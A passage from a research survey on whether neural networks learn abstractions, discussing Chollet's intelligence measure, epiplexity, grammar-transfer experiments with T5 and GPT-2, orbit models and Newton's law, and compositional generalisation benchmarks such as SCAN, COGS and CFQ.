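Hofstadter's puzzles also show how abstractions differ in level. Turning "ijk" into "ijl" requires the idea of a successor. Turning "ppqqrrss" into "ppqqrrtt" also requires treating a pair of letters as one letter. For "xyz", Hofstadter and Gabora report that most people find "wyz" the most satisfying answer. Reaching it requires noticing that "abc" starts the alphabet and "xyz" ends it, then reversing both the position and the direction of the change, so that the first letter moves back instead of the last letter moving forward.

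A network's average score depends on how many puzzles of each kind the test includes, and there is no obvious way to decide how many plain successor puzzles the "wyz" puzzle should count for. A network that can do only plain puzzles scores 90% on a test with nine plain puzzles and one reversed one, but 10% on a test with one plain puzzle and nine reversed ones. Averages also hide real differences in what a network can do. For example, *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* found that language models coped better with changes to the low-level rules of an artificial grammar than with changes to its high-level ones.

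### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet avoided the need for a unit of abstraction by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. The idea is that a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, on tasks that differ more from its training. He expressed these quantities as lengths of programs. Let H(s) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives t for free. For each task, let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, and Train the shortest program that performs best on the training situations. Chollet then defines three fractions:

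- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | system)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts on the task.
- Experience: E = Σ [H(Sol | systemₜ) − H(Sol | systemₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol). At each step t, one counts the relevant information in the data that the system doesn't yet have.
- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(Sol | Train, system) / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest answer to the training situations supplies.

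Each task contributes

value × skill × GD / (P + E),

averaged over the possible courses of training that lead to the required skill. Intelligence is the average over all tasks in a chosen range. The value of a task is a subjective weight, and Chollet recommends giving weight to tasks that matter to people.

Suppose the shortest solution takes 200 bits and a learner already has 80, so P is 0.4. If it learns the other 120 as soon as it sees them, E is 0.6. A slower learner starts with the same knowledge but retains only half of what it still lacks each time it sees the data. The data contain 120 bits it lacks the first time, then 60, then 30 and so on, nearly 240 in all, so its E is about 1.2. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the quick learner scores 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5 and the slow one 0.5 / (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.31, before multiplying by value and skill.

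The difficulty term also gives a reason to doubt that a good compressor generalises well, because the shortest program that fits past data can discard information that a later case requires. In Chollet's example, a point at −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and a point at 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both is "true if x is above zero". This program mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly.

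No one can compute these fractions exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never stop, and there is no general method for identifying them. The length of any working program is an upper limit on H. But P and E are each a difference between two values of H, and subtracting one upper limit from another can give a result that is too large or too small. Chollet hoped for a computable approximation, but thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully and advised comparing only systems with similar priors.

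Pretraining adds a further difficulty, because everything the network learned from the web counts as priors if the task begins after pretraining. One would then have to know how much of the solution the weights already contain, which is close to what one is trying to measure.

If it could be computed, the measure would show how well a system forms new abstractions from limited evidence. It would show much less about the abstractions the system already has, because a network that starts with the right rule faces almost no generalisation difficulty and so gets almost no credit. The definition itself can also be questioned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

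### Epiplexity

Another approach is to count the bits of structure in the data. Compressed length alone doesn't measure this, because a long random string can't be compressed but has no structure. In the 1980s Moshe Koppel proposed a measure called sophistication, which separates structure from randomness. It is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest set of which the string is a typical member. For 1,000 random letters, that set is "all strings of 1,000 letters", which takes very few bits to describe. But sophistication has the same problem as Chollet's measure. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that any formal system has a limit above which no one can prove that a particular string is that complex. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

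Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the observer's computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time T, they take the program P* that minimises the expected total

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the E here stands for an average. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the part that remains unpredictable. This is the two-part code of the compression argument with a time limit added, and the new step is to use the length of the model as a measure of the data.

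Cellular automata show the effect of the time limit. Each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30, so both rules had low epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which had high epiplexity. A network that can't run all 48 steps has to learn which patterns form, how they travel and what happens when they collide.

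That makes epiplexity an awkward measure of abstraction. In a further experiment with rule 54, a network that worked through the intermediate rows became the better predictor once it had enough computing power, probably because it had found the simple rule. At that point the epiplexity dropped abruptly. A higher epiplexity can therefore mean that a learner has missed the best abstraction and uses many partial ones instead. Epiplexity also counts rules and recurring facts together. In the capitalisation example, the letter map took 122 bits and ten irregular strings took 188. If those strings recur often enough to be worth storing, they contribute more to the epiplexity than the map does.

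Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the loss curve, adding up how far the loss on each token exceeds the final network's loss. If the losses on four successive tokens are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final network's loss is 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. This is again a difference between two upper limits, and they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous. Their stricter method encodes the training of a student network that learns from a teacher network's output. It is two to ten times slower and usually gives an estimate several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets alike, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the number of bits.

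The rankings are somewhat related to transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on the position-first format were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also found that higher epiplexity in the training data was associated with better performance on later tasks.

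Finer comparisons of epiplexity are less reliable. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) pretrained networks on data from synthetic programs and then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. Across very different programs, higher epiplexity tended to go with lower prediction error (rank correlation −0.64). But the paper also ran three searches for better programs. In two of them, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, even though the final one led to better predictions.

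A total can also be high because of structure that is irrelevant to the task. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two datasets of symbol sequences. The task was to tell whether two symbols near the end belonged to the same group. One dataset had elaborate repeating patterns, but the ending was informative in only 10% of the sequences. The other had simpler patterns and informative endings in 95%. The elaborate dataset had the better general score for learned structure in all three runs. But when Li changed the background patterns, the network trained on the simpler dataset did better in two of the three. Li's score was essentially the lowest loss the network reached, which can rank datasets differently from epiplexity. In the chess experiment, the format with the higher loss had the higher epiplexity. Li's result is therefore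 weak evidence against epiplexity, but Finzi and colleagues accept that their measure counts structure "irrespective of its content".

### Tasks with a known rule

Researchers who write the rule themselves avoid several of these difficulties. They know which examples the network saw in the task and how the test items differ from them. They can generate as many items as they need to tell rival rules apart, present the same rule in several formats, and train two networks that differ only in their pretraining. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* uses pairs of translation tasks with the same grammar and, apart from punctuation, no words in common, so a network can't use remembered word combinations from one task in the other. But researchers control only the task, and the web text used in pretraining may have contained similar grammars. Artificial rules, like other rules, also have no natural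 unit for measuring the amount of abstraction.

A network may also succeed without using the rule. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes this problem in RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern by choosing among eight figures. The designers made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape or size. A network could therefore find the right answer by taking the most common value of each attribute, and one that saw only the eight answers, without the pattern, was right about 90% of the time. Because the procedure that generated the answers was known, other researchers could trace the flaw to it and generate fairer sets of answers. Some networks that had scored well on the original puzzles did much worse with the new answers.

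## Transfer to new symbols as a test of abstraction

If training with one set of symbols makes a network better at a task with other symbols, the network has probably learned more than a surface pattern. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* applies this test to two pretrained language models, T5 with about 220 million weights and GPT-2 with 345 million.

### The same grammar with different words

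In every task of the experiment, the model translates sentences into a logical notation. "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes LIKE ( EMMA ) CCOMP SEE ( GIRL ), where CCOMP joins the two clauses. There are three tasks:

- Task B provides the final test. Its sentences come from COGS, a benchmark with an English-like grammar. The training sentences have at most two levels of nested clauses, and the test sentences have up to twelve. A second version of the test has phrases such as "on a tray" attached to the subject of the sentence, although in training they were attached only to objects.
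- Task A has the same grammar as task B but different nouns, verbs and connecting words, drawn from a word list. It includes the deep nesting and the longer subjects that are missing from task B's training sentences.
- Task C has the same sentences as task A, but the grammar of the translations is different, with the parts in reverse order.

The examples below follow the paper's format. In tasks A and C, "huave" plays the part of "that", and LG the part of CCOMP.

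| Task | Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | INCURVE ( SOKE ) LG UPON ( SOON ) |
| C | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | ( SOON ) UPON LG ( SOKE ) INCURVE |
| B, training | Emma liked that a girl saw | LIKE ( EMMA ) CCOMP SEE ( GIRL ) |
| B, test | Emma said that Liam hoped that a dog knew that the lion froze | SAY ( EMMA ) CCOMP HOPE ( LIAM ) CCOMP KNOW ( DOG ) CCOMP FREEZE ( LION ) |

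The researchers trained a model on about 34,000 examples of task A, then on about 24,000 training examples of task B, and then gave it the harder sentences of task B. They compared its score with that of a model that had trained on task B alone. The gain from task A is

Δ(A⇒B) = score after A and then B − score after B alone.

Practice on task A could help for reasons other than its grammar, such as getting the model used to long outputs full of brackets. Task C gives the model the same practice with the wrong grammar. If the benefit comes from the grammar, Δ(A⇒B) should be large and Δ(C⇒B) close to zero.

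The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each model translated without a single error, averaged over the two versions of the test.

| Model | B alone | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5, random starting weights | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2, random starting weights | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Task A therefore added 53 points for the pretrained T5 and about 40 for GPT-2, while task C added nothing. Individual runs varied a lot. On nested clauses, GPT-2 scored from 24% to 64%, depending on the vocabulary of task A and the random seed.

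The networks with random starting weights got more than 98% on task A sentences that they had not trained on, but training on task A raised their scores on task B by only about 2 points. So even a nearly perfect score on new sentences is little evidence of abstraction if the words are familiar.

The researchers found the same pattern with logical expressions, where the symbols stayed the same and the layout changed. The models practised operations such as "and" in expressions nested like a chain, then had to apply them in expressions that branched like a tree. T5 scored 70.1% without the practice, 88.9% with it, and 71.2% after practice in which the same symbols stood for other operations.

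### When the rule appears, and where

While training T5 on task A, the researchers saved a copy every 1,000 steps, then trained each copy on task B and tested it. T5 came within 10% of its best performance on task A about 48,000 steps before it did so on task B. This resembles grokking, except that T5 already scored high on withheld sentences from task A during the delay. Someone watching only that score would have stopped training too early.

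Transfer depended mostly on a small part of the network. A transformer divides its attention among heads that work in parallel, and T5 has 432 of them. The researchers switched off one head at a time and compared how much performance fell on task B's test and training sentences. Only about a dozen heads, mostly in the middle layers, mattered much more for the test sentences than for the training sentences. When the researchers kept the 36 highest-ranked heads fixed during training on task B, T5's score rose from 92.8% to 96.6%. Fixing 36 random heads made no difference. Training on task B had apparently been overwriting some of what the model had learned from task A, so a transfer test can underestimate abstraction.

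Larger models scored much higher. On nested clauses, the small, base and large versions of T5 scored 34%, 88% and 94% after task A, and three sizes of GPT-2 scored 4%, 49% and 69%. More examples of task A also helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from about 300 to 3,400 examples raised the score of the base version of T5 by about 50 points, but using 200 times as many raised it by only about 6 more.

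Practice on a wider variety of grammars had mixed effects. T5 scored 41.6% after practice on a grammar that only partly matched task B's. Adding three other mismatched grammars raised this to 55.3%, although one of them was the reversed grammar of task C. But when the practice already included the right grammar, adding the mismatched ones lowered the score from 88.2% to 74.0%. This fits the idea that broad training prepares a network for rules it has not seen but makes it somewhat less accurate on rules it has seen.

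The paper also proposes a measure of abstraction based on the gain. It takes the score after task A, subtracts the better of the two comparison scores, and divides by the score of a model trained on sentences as hard as the test. On nested clauses this gives (88.2 − 23.1) / 95.7 = 0.68 for T5 and 0.49 for GPT-2. In a version with real languages, where the models practised German–French translation before English–Romanian, the values were 0.21 and 0.11. T5 scored higher both times, but its value changed with the task, so the number describes a model on a particular task, not the model in general. The formula also gives every percentage point equal weight, however hard it is to gain.

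### What the gain shows about pretraining

Because task B has new words, the gain can't come from remembered word combinations, and the comparison with task C makes extra training or longer sentences unlikely explanations. That comparison is imperfect, though, because a model that has learned to write clauses backwards may have to unlearn this, which could hide some general benefit of practice. On nested clauses, T5 did worse after task C (15.4%) than with no practice (23.1%).

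What pretraining contributed is less clear. The experiment shows that pretraining made the models learn task A in a form that they could reuse. It does not show that they could pick up a grammar from a few sentences in a prompt, because they learned the words and notation of task A from thousands of examples. Ordinary text may already have given them something like the notions of subject, object and clause, to which they could attach new words. Or pretraining may leave the weights in a state from which any later training goes better, whatever the pretraining data were about. The random networks' scores on task A show that they were trainable, but not that they were as easy to train as the pretrained ones. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining a network on data with no language in it and measuring how much of the gain remains.

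Both models are also from 2019 and tiny by today's standards. One example is still enough to establish that a plain network can acquire a transferable grammar. But the effect may be larger in today's models, since it was still growing at the largest model sizes tested.

### From orbits to forces

Task B requires the same kind of translation as task A. Applying a rule to a different question is harder. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and can also be used to answer other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

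A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the planets' positions at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the network's squared error in predicting a planet's next position was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe", which fine-tunes copies of the network on many small datasets and measures how they extrapolate. In a simpler case, a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can move "left", move "right" or "stay". The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. The probe gives every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and has the copy label other sequences. It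 repeats this with 100 random labellings. A network that keeps track of the position should give both sequences the same label in each repetition.

Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the label that a fine-tuned copy gives it. The probe measures two probabilities:

- respecting state: P[m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)]
- distinguishing state: P[m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

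The test needs separate scores for respecting state and distinguishing it, since a network that labels everything 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer trained on the walker's moves scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

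An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were simple functions of these. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the state directly. The network's extrapolations had little in common with the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

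They also tested the force itself. Newton's law gives its strength as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force in thousands of solar systems, and then had a program search for the formula that best described the predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores the distance altogether. From the oracle's predictions the same program recovered the correct law all five times. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner that knew the state, although such a learner has a much easier job than the network, which must first work out the state from positions.

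Pretraining can help with new tasks even when a model does poorly on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on moves in the board game Othello. Pretraining did not improve their scores for respecting or distinguishing the state of the board. But a pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time when the new task was to tell which player had more pieces, compared with 75% for one without pretraining.

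### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's own processing had made much of the information easier to extract.

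Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data were too narrow. Every star in them had the same mass, while the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses, and the network lost part of its record of speed and distance during fine-tuning. This may well explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system. But the thousands of systems from which Vafa and colleagues derived the five formulas had stars of different masses, and the network's predictions for those were still wrong.

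The two results are also compatible. A linear probe shows that a network contains information about the force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses that information when learning something new. Even the first result falls short of recovering Newton's law, because the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe contains the term 1/r² but adds an extra expression instead of multiplying by the masses. They also chose which layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, so the score of 0.91 is somewhat inflated.

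Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly, and the linear probe found almost no trace of the energy law. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71 with the true energy, evidently because the networks learned to predict it during the fine-tuning itself.

### Kepler's rule or Newton's

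*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which positions lie close together. In its internal representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. This makes it hard for the network to compute a force that depends on distance.

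They then trained small transformers on exact coordinates, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They used linear probes to check how accurately each network represented two kinds of quantity, with 1 as a perfect fit:

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the long context had learned Kepler's rule, and the one with the short context had learned something much closer to Newton's. An ellipse is an abstraction common to orbits of every size and orientation, so the first network had learned more than surface patterns, but its abstraction is useful for fewer questions than the second network's.

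This is a problem for the argument that prediction leads to rules that work outside the training data. The network that followed Kepler's rule was the better predictor, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor a switch to Newton's law. Liu and colleagues got the forces by restricting the network's input, and they chose that restriction because they knew two successive positions are enough for Newton's law.

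However, none of these networks had broad pretraining. They saw plenty of data, but only about orbits, for which Kepler's rule is sufficient. Data that also covered falling stones and tides might favour Newton's more general law. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three broadly pretrained reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing numbers without saying that these were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. With only five solar systems and no fine-tuning, the test is too limited to show more than that.

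### Tuning only the input

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) tests models for abstraction. Its main experiments involve no further training, only a few examples in the prompt. In one task, the model must work out how a list of numbers changes. In another, called ACRE, it must infer which objects switch on a light.

GPT-4, then the strongest model available, solved 51% of the list problems but only 18% of the problems in which the first number of a list indicates which later number to pick. It solved 70% of a text version of RAVEN, the pattern puzzles with eight possible answers. LLaMA2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, solved 11% of the list problems and almost none of the others. Gendron and colleagues concluded that language models could not recognise new abstract patterns.

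They also fine-tuned LLaMA2 on RAVEN puzzles with one figure in each panel, which raised its score from about chance level to 98%. After training on puzzles written as numbers, the model solved 97% of puzzles written in words. But a model tuned on the worded puzzles solved only 56% of puzzles with four figures in each panel. So fine-tuning transferred much better to a new notation than to a new combination of rules.

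Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, confirmed that LLaMA2 does badly without further training, but questioned the conclusion drawn from this. They tuned only its embedding layer, the table that converts each token into the list of numbers that the rest of the network operates on, and kept everything else frozen. LLaMA2 then solved the text versions of ACRE and RAVEN almost perfectly, about as well as when they tuned the whole model. It still did poorly on the grid puzzles of ARC.

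The frozen network could also work with pictures. Yun and colleagues trained a small image network from scratch to turn pictures of objects into inputs for LLaMA2. On ACRE, this combination scored 95.5% when the pictures were already divided into separate objects and 75.8% with whole images. LLaMA2 with written descriptions and no tuning had scored 26.4%, which is below chance.

Researchers disagree about which of these results counts. For Gendron and colleagues, an abstract reasoner should work out a new rule from a few examples without retraining. Yun and colleagues consider this too strict. They argue that a classic database program is as abstract as software gets, yet it still needs its input in the right format. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that a thermostat can control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it is connected to different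 sensors. A richer system is too closely fitted to its surroundings to be switched over like this, but it can adapt. Immediate transfer may therefore be the wrong thing to look for if the aim is to find human-like intelligence, though it is exactly what engineers want if they need a model they can use for many tasks at little cost.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating forming an abstraction and already having one as the same thing. Gendron and colleagues tested whether models can form a rule from a handful of examples, and in 2023 they mostly could not. The frozen network's success is evidence that it already had some machinery useful for the puzzles. But its embedding layer was trained on thousands of examples, so what each task required was learned through gradient training.

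The analogy with the database program also holds only if the embedding layer just changes the format. Yun and colleagues admit that the layer might do part of the task itself, and that good results might come from matching the input to existing abilities without any general capacity for abstraction. They don't report a comparison with a frozen network of random weights, which would show how much the pretrained part contributes. They also used the original RAVEN puzzles, which have the flawed answer options.

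Their follow-up experiment gives a further reason for caution. They first tuned the embedding layer on RAVEN puzzles with one figure per panel, and then on a small number of puzzles with several figures. After the first round, tuning on 80 of the harder puzzles worked about as well as tuning on 8,000 without it. But a first round with randomly shuffled answers helped nearly as much. Shuffled puzzles have no rule to learn, so most of the benefit came from adapting to the words. In the grammar experiment, practice with the wrong rule did not help, so its result is stronger evidence of abstraction.

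## Grammar: new combinations and general categories

The grammar experiment with T5 and GPT-2 replaced the words and kept the rules. Another test for abstraction keeps both and changes only how the words are combined, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Researchers first tested whether modern networks can handle new combinations, an ability called compositional generalisation, with invented languages, where they can list every combination and choose which ones the network sees.

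### Commands and sentences from invented grammars

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of 13 words for giving commands. The network translates each command into a sequence of actions:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

LTURN is a left turn, and "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. SCAN has 20,910 commands, each with exactly one right answer. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual type for translation. The table gives the score of the best design on each test.

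| Commands in the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which occurred only on its own in training | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which occurred only on its own in training | 1.2% |

The networks were good at recombining parts that had appeared in many combinations in training. After training on 4% of the commands, about 840, one network got about 93% of the others right. But the networks almost never got "jump twice" right, although they had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice". "Turn left" was easier because its action had also appeared in training as part of other commands, such as "walk left".

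A network with the rule "to do X twice, do X and then X again" would need no examples of "jump twice" to carry it out. Lake and Baroni's network got only 38% of the remaining combinations right when its training data included 8 different combinations of "jump", and 88% when it included 32. Even a network that did well made odd errors, such as carrying out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

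However, the training data for the "jump" test were ambiguous. "Jump" appeared thousands of times but never with "twice", so a learner could reasonably conclude that the two don't combine. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) adds that SCAN does not always test the generalisation it was designed for. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of translating actions back into commands.

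Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, came closer to English. Their benchmark, which also supplied the test sentences for T5 and GPT-2, has networks translate sentences into logical formulas. COGS has 21 kinds of gap between the training sentences and the final test, of two broad types:

- In a lexical gap, a familiar word appears in a new position. The training set has the hedgehog only as a subject, and the test has "The baby liked the hedgehog".
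- In a structural gap, the shape of the sentence is new, as with the deeper nesting and longer subjects that T5 had to handle.

Networks without any pretraining scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences and 16–35% on the gaps. Nearly all their successes on the gaps were on lexical ones, and they scored close to zero on structural ones. Making the transformer five times larger did not help, and giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped only with lexical gaps. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a network can handle lexical gaps by filling fixed templates, so structural gaps are the better test of whether it can build new sentences out of parts.

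The way COGS writes its formulas may partly explain the structural failures. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas strongly affected the scores. One possible difficulty is that COGS numbers each item by its position in the sentence, so longer sentences need more numbers. But Kim and Linzen had already checked this for deep nesting and found that only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In 90% of the errors, the network stopped too early, which suggests that it had learned roughly how long answers usually are. Pretraining alone helped little, since the pretrained T5 still got most such sentences wrong until it had practised on the same grammar.

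### Measuring how new a combination is

Both benchmarks rely on the researchers' intuition about which combinations are new enough. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced this intuition with a calculation. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The two sets contain the same atoms but different compounds.

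Let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The divergence between the sets is

D = 1 − Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The low value for compounds means that it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. For example, if the whole test set consists of one compound that makes up 1% of the training set, the divergence is 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. With α = 0.5 it would be 0.9.

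They then searched for ways to divide a dataset that maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less. Their dataset contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which the network translates into database queries. Compound divergence is 0 when the questions are divided at random, 0.06 when they are divided by length, and about 0.7 with the new method. So a popular test of composition, training on short questions and testing on long ones, changes the combinations little and adds other difficulties.

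The accuracy of all three kinds of network that Keysers and colleagues tested fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and was low at high divergence. A learner that had extracted the rules should hardly be affected, because the atoms stay the same. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept reducing the errors on this dataset but did not solve the problem at any size tested. In a 2022 experiment summarised in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger pretrained models generally did no better than smaller ones after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. When the models were given examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better than smaller ones, but they still scored below smaller fine-tuned models.

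### Practice at learning new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed how a standard transformer is trained without changing its architecture. They used meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which the network trains on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network sees some examples, such as what "skip" and "jump twice" mean, and must interpret a new combination, such as "skip twice". Because the grammar changes every time, remembering it doesn't help with the next task. The network can improve only by getting better at inferring meanings from the examples and combining them.

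Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who saw 14 examples from an invented language and then interpreted ten new instructions. The people gave the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of one symbol. Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training data at about the human rate, which makes the resemblance less surprising.

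With a related method, the network's error rate was below 1% on the lexical tests of SCAN and COGS, including the "jump" test that all 180 earlier designs had failed. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, meta-learning also enabled a network to handle unseen combinations of colours and animals from examples. Like people, it did better when the examples of each kind were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

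Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection therefore fails for words in new positions, since an ordinary transformer can acquire the necessary bias from training. But the researchers designed the training for this purpose, and the benchmark results do not cover new sentence structures. Ordinary text often introduces an unfamiliar name or term and then uses it, so broad pretraining may give a network some of the same practice, though the experiment does not show how much.

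### More data or more combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether size alone could do the job. They built each task by choosing K modules from a stock of M and adding them together, with different strengths:

y = Ω · ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x).

Each Θ_k is a table of numbers that defines one module, z_k is that module's strength, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Ω turns the result into an output. A plain feedforward network received the input x and a description of the task, and had to produce y for module combinations that were not in its training data.

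Networks did better on new combinations as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. When each task combined three of 16 modules, the networks' outputs explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct answers on new tasks. This was true whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence or a few examples.

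The result is a concrete case of a rule needing a smaller network than a list. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can compute all the combinations, to a given accuracy, with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They did not prove that training will find this solution, which the argument for pretraining assumes as its third premise.

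Size was not enough when the training data had certain gaps. The networks failed if a module never appeared in training, or if one group of modules never appeared with the others. In the second case, several ways of combining the groups fit the data, so no learner could know which was right. SCAN's "jump" test has much the same gap, because "jump" appears only by itself in training. Rare modules also hurt performance, but having a few modules that were far more common than the rest did not.

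*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators trained on four shapes in eight colours. Training on more combinations of shape and colour helped the generators produce new combinations, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. With 10,000 images covering three quarters of the 32 combinations, the generators got both the shape and the colour right on every combination left out of training.

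But a network can sometimes handle a new combination without combining anything. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply several functions to a string of letters, one after another. Suppose a network has been trained to find the most frequent letter and then sort the result. Reversing the order always gives the same answer, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and a single letter needs no sorting. The network can therefore solve the reverse order by reusing what it learned for the first.

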